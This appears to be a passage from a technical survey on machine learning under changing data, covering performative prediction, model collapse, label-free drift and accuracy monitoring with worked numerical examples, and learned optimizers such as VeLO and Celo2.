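In all these experiments, the data changed for reasons unrelated to the model. In real use, people often react to predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that forecasts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

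They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining picks the model with the lowest expected loss on the data that the current model produced:

θ(next) = the θ′ that minimises the expected loss on D(θ(current))

A model is stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model.

For example, suppose a video site shows a video more prominently when it predicts a longer watch time. If the site predicts p minutes, people watch for 10 + e·p minutes on average, where e measures how strongly viewers respond to the site's choices. If the loss is squared error, the best prediction is the average, so each round of retraining replaces p with 10 + e·p.

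With e = 0.5 and a first prediction of 10, the predictions are 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. At 20, the average watch time is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so the prediction is correct and retraining leaves it alone. With e = 1.2, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 and so on, and they grow without limit. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by e, so retraining settles only if e is between −1 and 1. (A negative e means that the prediction undermines itself, as when a forecast of clear roads attracts drivers.)

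The general condition has the same form. Let e now be the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Let γ be the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, and let β be the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the parameters or the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

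e < γ / β

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most eβ/γ. In the video example, the squared error has γ = β = 2, so e must be below 1 for this bound to guarantee that the distance shrinks.

The limit can't be relaxed in general, because for any larger e, retraining never converges in some cases. The theorem also requires the loss to curve upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, and a typical neural network's loss doesn't. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that if any of the assumptions fails, retraining may still converge but isn't guaranteed to.

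*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) showed that a penalty on large predictions can restore convergence even when the response is strong. With e = 1.2 and a penalty equal to the square of the prediction, each round replaces p with (10 + 1.2p)/2, which converges to 12.5. But the penalty stabilizes the predictions by making them too low, so the site would predict 12.5 minutes when people watched for 10 + 1.2 × 12.5 = 25 minutes.

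Hardt answers that a site that only needs to rank its videos can ignore the overall level. If 90% of a video's clicks came from its position on the page and 10% from its quality, suitably adjusted retraining would eventually rank videos by quality. This holds when every video responds equally to promotion, but otherwise the ranking can be wrong. For example, suppose video A has a base watch time of 10 minutes and e = 0.2, while video B has a base of 8 minutes and e = 0.6. Without a penalty, retraining settles at 10/0.8 = 12.5 minutes for A and 8/0.4 = 20 minutes for B. It ranks B first because people respond more to B's promotion.

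### Stable models and best models

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. In the video example, no other model would predict the data it produces more accurately, because the stable prediction has no average error and the spread of watch times is the same for any prediction.

The stable value and the value with the lowest error differ in a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues. The coin comes in two types, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. For the first type, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + eθ. With μ = 0.2 and e = 0.2, the stable value is θ = μ/(1 − e) = 0.25. The model then forecasts heads with probability 75%, which matches the true probability, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. The value with the lowest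 error is θ = μ/(1 − 2e) = 0.333. That model is miscalibrated, because it forecasts 83.3% when the true probability is 76.7%, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the miscalibration adds.

Retraining can't find this better model because each round fits the current data without accounting for how the new model would change them. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and best models are close together when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is strongly curved.

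A model with the lowest prediction error may still lead to outcomes nobody wants. Suppose a bank charges a group of borrowers more interest when it forecasts more defaults, and the extra interest causes more of them to default, so that the group's default rate in percent is 10 + 0.5 × forecast. Retraining settles at a forecast of 20%, which is perfectly calibrated because 20% of the group then default. But half of those defaults happen only because the bank acted on the forecast.

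### The Lucas critique

Economists face a related problem when they fit a model to data from one economic policy and use it to predict the effects of another, a practice Robert Lucas criticised in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy can change the relationships the model relies on. For example, past data might show that unemployment is low when inflation is high. If a government then raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs might not last.

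Deploying a new model is itself a change of policy, so a bank's records from its old approval rule may mislead it about a new one, as they did for the lender who judged applicants by their footwear. Stock predictors that earned less after publication may be another example. Retraining helps only once the new rule has been in use long enough to produce outcomes, and by then the bank has already borne the cost of any mistake. The theory of performative prediction also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Lucas's argument gives a reason to doubt this, since people may keep learning how a rule works after it is introduced.

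### Opponents who adapt

Fraudsters and malware authors deliberately try to make a detector's predictions wrong. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example of this kind of response, which can be read as a story about fraud. A bank forecasts what share of the payments through some channel will be fraudulent. If the forecast is one half or more, the bank blocks suspicious payments and the fraudsters leave, so the share falls to zero. If the forecast is lower, all the payments turn out to be fraudulent. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The forecast with the lowest squared error is one half, which is wrong by one half every time.

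In real security data, detectors that are never updated can fail badly, but changes in behaviour don't always hurt them. In Dasari's network-traffic experiments, a detector without updates ended up with 29% accuracy, while scheduled retraining kept it at 84%. These figures exaggerate the usual danger, because Dasari combined traffic from contrasting days and added artificial changes. Dasari also examined 590,000 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Between the earlier and later payments, 190 of the 428 input variables changed significantly, yet the model showed no consistent loss of accuracy. But its error rate was so erratic that an ADWIN alarm used up all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings.

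None of these measurements separates attackers' reactions to the detector from other changes in traffic or payments. That would require comparing attacks on systems that use the detector with attacks on similar systems that don't.

Opponents can also exploit how a model is retrained. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) warns that retraining only on a recent window of data discards old behaviours that may reappear later. An attacker could therefore wait until an old technique has left the window, then reuse it. Nearly identical apps also appear in large numbers and can fill much of the window, leaving little room for rarer kinds.

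### Training on the output of models

Language models affect their own future training data when text they have written reaches the web and developers collect it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output for several generations. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive and wrong text. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every generation.

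Sampling explains part of the loss. Suppose a phrase makes up one in every 1,000 phrases in the original text, and each generation trains on 1,000 phrases from the previous model. The first sample has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of missing the phrase. A model trained on that sample may never produce the phrase, and then no later generation can relearn it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers normally add generated text to their existing data instead of replacing that data. When the researchers kept the original data and the data generated in every later round, the models did not collapse. For linear regression, they proved that the error stays below a fixed limit however many rounds of training follow.

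By 2025 the dispute was partly about what counts as collapse. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even a small fixed share of generated data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because an error can stop growing and still be higher than with real data alone. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions.

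Hardt (2026) calculates how quickly real data correct the errors a model inherits. If each round trains on 10% fresh real text and 90% output from the latest model, the gap between the model and the real distribution shrinks by 10% a round, leaving about a tenth of it after 22 rounds. If developers also keep all the earlier data, the gap shrinks much more slowly, because old generated text dilutes each new batch of real text. With the same proportions in each new batch, the gap after t rounds is roughly proportional to 1/t^0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

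These results can't show whether collapse will happen, because Hardt assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output never changes, so the analysis leaves out the sampling losses that make rare phrases disappear. Hardt also assumes the real distribution stays fixed. If the world changes, the original data go out of date. Keeping them may prevent collapse, but the model still needs new real data to learn what has changed.

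## Can falling accuracy be noticed before the true outcomes are known?

Some of the retraining alarms in the previous section went off when errors rose, which works only if the true outcomes are known quickly. A bank that makes two-year loans may wait many months to learn that its latest approvals were bad. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples. A fraudulent payment may go undetected until the customer disputes it, and a subscription service can't tell that a user has left until the user has been inactive for a while. In the meantime, engineers monitor what they can see immediately, mainly the inputs and the model's confidence.

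### Testing the inputs for drift

A two-sample test measures how unlikely the difference between two sets of records would be if both came from the same distribution. The monitoring team compares each new batch with a reference set from a period when the model worked well. In the loan example, 20% of past applicants had a missed payment. If 125 of the next 500 applicants (25%) have one, the gap is 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in 200 batches, so the test signals drift.

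For a numerical input such as income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of old and new applicants below each income and takes the largest difference. Images have too many inputs to test one by one. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) got the best results by using an already trained classifier to reduce each image to a few numbers and testing those.

Another common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts an input's values into bins and compares the share of old cases in each bin, p, with the share of new cases, q:

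PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p)

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI above 0.1 as a sign of drift, but small batches often exceed that by chance. With ten bins and a large reference set, about 35% of batches of 100 would exceed 0.1 even if nothing had changed, compared with about 2% of batches of 200. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and likewise found frequent false alarms below about 200 cases. Even at a 2% rate, a model with 50 inputs would set off about one false alarm per batch. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. In the simulations, it greatly reduced false alarms but often caused real drift to be missed.

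A model may stay as accurate as before even when its inputs really have changed, as with the online payments that Dasari examined. It is more dangerous when accuracy falls while the inputs stay the same. This happened with the loan model's concept drift, which no test of the inputs could have detected.

*What Changed?* (2026) found both kinds of failure in experiments. A detector trained to tell old inputs from new ones picked up covariate shift within 1,000 cases, but it missed every change of concept (a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes) in two standard artificial data streams. At its default settings, a detector that tracks errors, and so needs outcomes, raised alarms in 80% of runs in which nothing had changed. It also classified every covariate shift as a change of concept, which could lead a team to retrain a model when recalibrating it would be enough. Such results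 are hard to compare across papers. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) reports that researchers test detectors with different models, procedures and measures of success, and that these choices affect how well a detector appears to perform.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer, and its confidence is the largest of these. If a model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy, so one can estimate accuracy on new cases by averaging the model's confidence in them. But a model that was calibrated on old data may be overconfident on new data.

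*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate accuracy from a model's confidence figures without treating them as probabilities of being right. Suppose a model is right about 920 of 1,000 held-out cases from the old data. The method sets a confidence threshold, say 0.65, so that 80 of these cases, the number of errors, fall below it. If 150 of the next 1,000 cases fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The 150 cases needn't be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as the number of cases below the threshold still matches the number of errors.

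Garg and colleagues tested this mainly on image classifiers. They first rescaled each model's confidence to fit the old data. Their best version replaced confidence with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the answers. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| What changed | Average confidence | Fitted threshold |
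|---|---|---|
| New collections and artistic styles of ImageNet photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Artificial blur, noise and similar damage to ImageNet photographs | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| New kinds of object within 26 familiar classes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The threshold gave better estimates throughout, but they were still far off in the last row, where a network that had learned each class from some kinds of object was tested on other kinds. The bank has the same problem with seasonal workers, since it can't use its old records to learn how the model's confidence relates to its errors on a group missing from them.

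### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another approach compares several models, because how often two models give the same answer can be measured without knowing the right answers. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 image and text benchmarks. On many of these, plotting the networks' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data gave almost a straight line, once the percentages were rescaled with the standard probit transform. Plotting the agreement between pairs of networks in the same way gave a line with nearly the same slope and height. One can therefore fit the agreement line without any new outcomes and use it in place of the accuracy line.

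For example, CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of an older image test. With the probit transform written as Φ⁻¹, the agreement line there was

Φ⁻¹(new) = 0.857 · Φ⁻¹(old) − 0.205

A network with 95% accuracy on the old test has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the line gives 1.205, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.6%. The true accuracy line gives 87.9%. The refined method had an average error of about 2 percentage points or less on seven of the eight data sets where the lines held, and 3.9 points on the eighth.

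Users can also check whether the method is likely to work by seeing whether the agreement rates fall on a line. They did not for tumour slides from other hospitals or photographs from other wildlife cameras, and the average error there was about 5 points. The two lines matched only for neural networks, so a bank using decision trees couldn't rely on the method. A team with only one network can compare versions saved at different stages of training, which gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two data sets.

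Agreement between models can be misleading because models often make the same mistakes. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, a 2026 paper on automated triage, two models were each wrong in just under 20% of cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. Of all the system's errors, 57% occurred when the models agreed. Baek and colleagues' method can allow for shared errors only if the relation between agreement and accuracy is the same on new data as on old data.

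### Why no estimate works for every shift

Suppose a bank's model predicts that 100 new applicants will all repay, with 95% confidence for 80 of them and 70% for the other 20. Nobody knows yet which predictions are right. Here are two possibilities:

| Model's confidence | Applicants | Right if the old relation holds | Right if the relation has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 76 | 50 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 10 |
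| Total | 100 | 90 | 60 |

The inputs, predictions and confidence figures are the same in both cases, with an average confidence of 90% whether the accuracy is 90% or 60%. Other models trained on the old data would also give the same answers in both cases, so measuring their agreement doesn't help. Any formula using this data would therefore give the same estimate in both cases, and even the safest estimate, 75%, is wrong by 15 points either way. Adding more applicants without known outcomes wouldn't change this.

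Garg and colleagues proved the general result that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift determine the new relation between inputs and outcomes. Knowing that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, but not which, isn't enough. Suppose the share of the bank's applicants with a missed payment rises from 20% to 50%. If this is covariate shift, 425 of every 1,000 applicants would default, and the loan model makes 125 errors. If it is label shift, 600 would default, triple the earlier rate, and the model makes 140 errors.

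Leest and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because a database fault replaces some users' activity with zero, which doesn't change how likely they are to leave. The researchers simulated both and tested two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers it finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Reweighting assumes that the users have changed, and matching assumes that only the recording of their activity has changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

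| What happened | Assume no change in F1 | Reweighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was true, and when both changes happened, assuming no change beat both. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend recording faults in the data pipeline directly, then reproducing them on old cases with known outcomes. This generally improved their estimates, but it requires engineers to have already been monitoring the part that breaks.

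### Recent tests of these estimates

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on 29 data sets using 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy on new data, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed ordering. They conclude that current methods do well on artificial image damage but generally fail on natural shifts. This is too harsh on the better methods. The fitted threshold had a correlation above 0.7 on 19 of the 29 data sets, and the agreement method on 20, including many with natural shifts.

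However, the methods' failures included some on medical images. On chest X-rays, the threshold method's correlation was 0.05 and the agreement method's was −0.53. On tumour slides they were 0.30 and −0.64. Choosing a model by agreement would therefore have tended to favour the worse ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence about particular groups caused some of the failures. In one set of portraits, most blond people in the training data were women, and the models confidently classified blond men as not blond. A hospital also couldn't learn from a good ranking how far its own model's accuracy had fallen.

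In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 70 tests on each of eight networks that look for targets among radar echoes from the sea. When the networks only had to tell targets from background, estimates based on average confidence differed from the true error rate by an average of 32 percentage points, and estimates based on the fitted threshold differed by 27. These averages give equal weight to each range of true error rates, so rare severe failures count as much as common mild ones. Both methods underestimated the error rate most when it was high, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

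Zang and colleagues' own method compares the network's output with the proportions of each class in the training data. If targets made up 10% of the training data and the network now labels 40% of cases as targets, at least 30% of its answers must be wrong, assuming targets are still as common as before. The two versions of this method were off by only 3.8 and 2.2 points. But label shift would violate that assumption, and they acknowledge that errors that leave the overall proportions unchanged may be undetectable. The loan model's concept drift is an example, because the model still refuses 20% of applicants.

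Better calibration also helps with some kinds of shift. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) note that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They calibrated each class separately and combined several confidence measures, which cut the error in estimating performance on real-world classification tasks by 43% compared with earlier methods. They focused on changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner, where the right answer for each patient stays the same.

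A team may need only an alarm when accuracy falls, not an estimate of accuracy. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) generate many slightly different versions of a network's final layer, all plausible given the training data. Their alarm goes off if the largest disagreement between any version and the main model is unusually high for a batch of that size. They capped the false-alarm rate on unchanged data at 10%. With 50 new cases, the alarm detected harmful shifts 69% of the time for heart-disease patients at other hospitals, 74% for CIFAR-10.1 and 99% for tumour slides. With 10 cases, the rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. The alarm rarely went off on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where accuracy had barely fallen. Results on the heart-disease data varied widely between runs, and the method's guarantees depend on assumptions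 about the shift. For the 100 applicants above, the alarm would give the same result whether accuracy was 90% or 60%.

### How many fresh outcomes a monitor needs

A small random sample of true outcomes removes the need for such assumptions. Suppose a model used to be 90% accurate and its owner wants to notice a fall to 85%. The owner accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. In the standard formula, these choices correspond to the constants 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of labels needed is

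n = [(1.645 · √(0.90 · 0.10) + 0.842 · √(0.85 · 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250

The alarm goes off if accuracy on those 250 cases is below about 87%. Smaller falls need many more labels:

| Fall in accuracy | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 70 |
| 90% to 85% | 250 |
| 90% to 88% | 1,500 |
| 90% to 89% | 5,700 |

These figures apply when the old accuracy is known exactly. If the owner must estimate it from a sample, detecting the fall to 85% takes about 540 labels from each period.

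The labelled cases must also represent current ones. The bank's 250 completed two-year loans describe only applicants it approved two years ago. This kind of monitoring suits tasks where an expert can check the prediction soon after it is made, such as reading scans, where a radiologist can review a random sample. Even then, monitoring rare conditions requires many patients. If 5% of patients have a disease, a hospital needs about 250 who have it, and so about 5,000 patients in total, to tell whether the share of cases its model detects has fallen from 90% to 85%.

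Dolin and colleagues discuss substitutes for missing outcomes, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. A substitute can hide the problem it is supposed to reveal, as billing codes did for Epic's first sepsis model. A language model could also supply labels, but its errors would affect the estimate of accuracy.

### Checking repeatedly

The calculation above covers a single test. If the owner repeats the test every month on new cases and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing again after each new label, using all the labels so far, would almost certainly give a false alarm eventually.

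A sequential test accounts for repeated looks at the results. One simple version keeps a score that starts at 1. The owner multiplies the score by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.944, after each correct prediction and by 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, after each error. Each factor is the probability of that result at 85% accuracy divided by its probability at 90%. While accuracy stays at 90%, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.944 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the owner looks. If accuracy is 85% from the start, the score reaches 20 after roughly 250 labels on average.

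This test reacts slowly if the model works well for a long time first. After 500 labels at 90% accuracy, the score has typically fallen to about 0.004, and if accuracy then drops to 85%, the score takes roughly 450 more labels to return to 1. A method called CUSUM avoids this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, so the user sets the alarm level based on how long, on average, it should run before that happens.

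Some sequential methods use estimates in place of the true outcomes. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) describes one by Amoukou and others that estimates the model's losses when labels are missing and runs a sequential test on the estimates. Such a test can control false alarms due to chance, but it still relies on the estimates being accurate after the shift.

### The case for formal monitoring in medicine

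Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace sporadic manual checks with tests that have stated error rates and assumptions. They propose testing separately for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. The performance test presumes that accuracy has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which clinicians choose, and raises an alarm only if the evidence contradicts this. Separating the tests makes sense, since a hospital shouldn't withdraw a working model merely because its patients have changed.

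The test needs more labels when it allows a tolerance. If τ is 5 points and accuracy was 90%, a fall to exactly 85% is still acceptable and should rarely raise an alarm. Detecting a fall to 80% then takes about 340 labels, compared with 70 without a tolerance. The tests also compare two fixed points in time, so a hospital that ran them every month would need a sequential version.

In the proposed procedure, the hospital tests performance only after it finds a significant change in the data. This requires fewer outcome labels if the change shows in the inputs. But the procedure's test for concept drift also needs these labels, and a hospital that has them could test accuracy directly. The hospital will also miss some real losses of accuracy because the data test did not detect the change.

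Dolin and colleagues also warn that average accuracy can hide harm to particular groups of patients. Checking five groups separately for a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% takes about 250 labels per group, or 1,250 in total, and more if the hospital corrects for running five tests. Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of labels and the identification of affected groups among the unsolved problems.

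## Do training methods learned from past training runs work on new ones?

Learning from records of past training runs could save much trial and error, as long as new runs resemble the old ones in the ways the learned method depends on.

### Records of past experiments

For a long time, most details of an experiment were lost once the paper was published. *Experiment databases* (Vanschoren, Blockeel and colleagues, 2012) describes a database of over 650,000 classification experiments, built to prevent this loss. The database links each result to the exact algorithm, settings and data set, and to measurable properties of the data, such as the number of input variables. A researcher can query the records, fit a model that recommends an algorithm for a new data set or, more recently, have a language model read them. The database can also hold negative results, which journals seldom publish. Without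 negative results, the records are incomplete in the same way as a bank's loan files, which don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Vanschoren and colleagues also wanted records from a wide range of conditions. For example, whether logistic regression or a decision tree does better depends strongly on the amount of training data, which many published comparisons never vary. A recommender fitted to those comparisons would make bad recommendations for data sets of other sizes.

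The project grew into OpenML, a public website where each task specifies what to predict and which cases to use for training and testing. Users train models on their own computers and upload the predictions and settings, and the server scores everyone's predictions in the same way. Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2025), in *OpenML*, reviewed 1,528 papers that cite the site. About 74% used its data sets, but only 4.3% reused its experimental results, and 1.8% contributed any. Three quarters of the papers that contributed results had a core OpenML developer as a co-author. Still, a few contributors can supply a lot of data. One group ran seven algorithms with many different settings on up to 119 OpenML data sets and collected more than 4 million results.

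Bischl and colleagues found that conclusions drawn from the site's records depend heavily on how contributors picked the tasks and settings. The records also go out of date, because old programs often don't run with current software and deep learning has made many data sets of hand-made image, text and speech features obsolete.

### Starting from settings that worked before

Before training a model, an engineer has to choose its hyperparameters, such as how far to move the weights at each step. Engineers usually try many combinations, and each trial is a complete training run. An experienced engineer begins with combinations that worked on similar data.

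Wei, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Neural Processes for Hyperparameter Optimization*, automated this habit. Their network predicts how well each untried combination will do and how uncertain that prediction is. The program tries the most promising combination, adds the result to its records and predicts again. Past data sets supply the first combinations to try, the network's initial weights and extra observations. These observations count for more if the old data set resembles the new one. In tests on 100 OpenML data sets, the method beat 11 alternatives while borrowing from only two other data sets, chosen at random. Other methods that used past data sets helped only at the very beginning, while a standard method that learned only from the current data set improved as its trials accumulated.

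Using more past data sets generally helped, but with 50 the results got slightly worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that the extra data sets added noise, which would be the same trade-off as in the theory of drift.

A simpler approach is to learn one list of settings for everyone to try in order. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies*, ran 1,000 combinations of settings for each of five families of training rule on 1,162 small tasks, five times each. That comes to about 29 million training runs. They scored a list by its best result on each task:

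total loss = Σ over tasks of (lowest loss that any setting on the list achieves)

They built the list one setting at a time, always adding the one that lowered this total most. Suppose setting A has losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 on three tasks, B has 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, and C has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. A comes first because its losses have the lowest sum, 1.3. C comes second, although it is the worst on average, because it does well on the task where A does badly. A and C together bring the total down to 0.5, whereas A and B would only bring it down to 1.2.

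Lists also worked on kinds of model they had not been learned from. Lists learned without any recurrent networks, or without any autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input), needed about a tenth as many trials on the excluded kind as random search did. But it took more than 100 training tasks to get near the best performance, and lists learned on models of one size did steadily worse the more a new model differed from that size. A list learned on a mixture of sizes did not have this problem.

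On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the list slightly beat the usual training recipe after 67 trials. Others had already tuned that recipe, so beating it without any knowledge of the problem is an achievement. However, few teams could afford 67 full training runs of a large model.

### How a learned optimizer works

Choosing settings leaves the training rule itself as people designed it. A learned optimizer replaces that rule with a small neural network.

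Training changes a model's weights in steps. At each step, the computer calculates a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The simplest rule subtracts a multiple of it:

new weight = old weight − step size · gradient

Adam, the standard hand-designed rule for many years, divides a running average of recent gradients by their typical size. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

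Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe the design on which several recent learned optimizers build. For each weight in the model, the small network receives 39 numbers. They include the weight, its gradient, running averages of the gradient over roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, the typical size of gradients in the same row and column of the layer, and the number of steps so far. The network has only 197 parameters of its own. It outputs a direction d and a magnitude m, which determine the update:

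change = 0.001 · d · e^(0.001 · m)

new weight = old weight − change

If d is 0.5 and m is 200, the weight falls by about 0.0006. The same small network updates each weight separately, so one can apply it to a model of any size.

Finding good values for the 197 parameters takes two nested loops. The inner loop is an ordinary training run that starts a model from random weights, trains it with the small network for up to a few thousand steps, and records the average loss, J. The outer loop adjusts the small network to lower J, and repeats this over many runs and tasks.

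Calculating an exact gradient through thousands of inner steps gives very noisy results, so researchers usually estimate it by trial. They shift the parameters φ by a random amount ε in one direction and then the other, and compare the two training runs:

estimated gradient = [J(φ + ε) − J(φ − ε)] · ε / (2σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random shifts. If the run with φ + ε has the lower loss, the outer loop moves φ in the direction of ε. Averaging over many shifts reduces the noise. To save compute, a common variant updates φ every 50 steps of the inner run instead of waiting for the run to end.

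For a learned optimizer, a single "case" is a whole training run. A new run can differ from past ones in its task (the data or the kind of model), model size, or length. The optimizer generalizes to each kind of change if it still trains models well after that change.

### VeLO

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) used by far the most compute of any attempt, about 4,000 months of time on TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. Training used 1,000 to 4,000 chips at a time for about four weeks. A larger network takes in information about each layer of the model, the loss and the fraction of training completed, and generates the parameters of the tiny network that updates the layer's weights. VeLO therefore learns the direction and size of each update, and how the size should change over the run. Its inner runs covered randomly generated image, text and other models, with fast tasks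 appearing more often than slow ones to limit the compute needed.

Without any tuning, VeLO beat Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 test tasks. Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss on about half of the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14%. But each test model could train on one chip in under an hour, and the tasks resembled those VeLO was trained on.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed rules at their default settings on four larger tasks from an independent benchmark. VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one task, which used data about molecules. On ImageNet photographs, its training loss was more than double the best, although its loss on held-out photographs was the lowest. They also found that VeLO reduced training loss no faster than the hand-designed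 rules.

They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because users must tell it how many steps the run will last. On one task it met the benchmark's target in time only when they entered 75% of the real number of steps, and on another only when they entered 100%. Many hand-designed schedules also need the planned length, which weakens this objection. But entering the true number isn't always best, so a careful user would have to try several.

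Rezk and colleagues give two likely reasons for the disagreement. The original comparison on this benchmark tested VeLO only against Adam, although different update rules work best on different tasks, and most of the original evidence came from tasks close to those VeLO was trained on. The second reason also affects whether VeLO saves compute overall. If VeLO halved the compute needed for training, it would make up for the compute used to create it only after people had applied it to jobs that would otherwise take 8,000 TPU-months, and those would have to be new jobs. According to Moudgil and colleagues, VeLO failed to generalize to models with more than 600 million parameters, which include those that take the most compute to train.

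### Why learning less helped

The next advances came from simpler systems that took less compute to train. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) trained a learned optimizer in 24 GPU-hours (hours on a single graphics processor). They first trained the rule that updates each weight, then froze it and trained a separate network to control the overall step size. Training both at once made the optimizer fit its few training tasks too closely.

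They also varied those tasks by rescaling the models' weights. At the start of an inner run, the program divides all of a model's weights by a random factor, say 100, and multiplies them by that factor whenever it uses them. The model computes the same outputs, but its stored weights are 100 times smaller and their gradients 100 times larger. The small network therefore receives weights and gradients of widely varying sizes from the same underlying task.

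Celo beat 15 hand-designed optimizers and VeLO on a varied set of new tasks, but it did not carry over to large models. Its successor, Celo2, did carry over, after only 4.5 GPU-hours of training. Celo2 was trained on four image-classification tasks with pictures shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the models it had been trained on. Celo2 stayed stable and reached a lower loss than VeLO and a tuned AdamW. It also worked over 50,000 steps on ImageNet, 25 times the length of its longest training run. On Atari games, it about matched AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving early.

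Two changes accounted for most of the difference. Celo2 normalizes its updates by dividing those in each layer by their typical size, so only their relative sizes and signs matter. The user then chooses the step size and its schedule, as with AdamW. The small network no longer outputs a magnitude.

The settings that worked best in the language experiments suggest why this helped.

| Language model | Best step size for Celo2 | Best step size for AdamW |
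|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 0.000464 | 0.01976 |
| 124 million parameters | 0.0002 | 0.0048 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |

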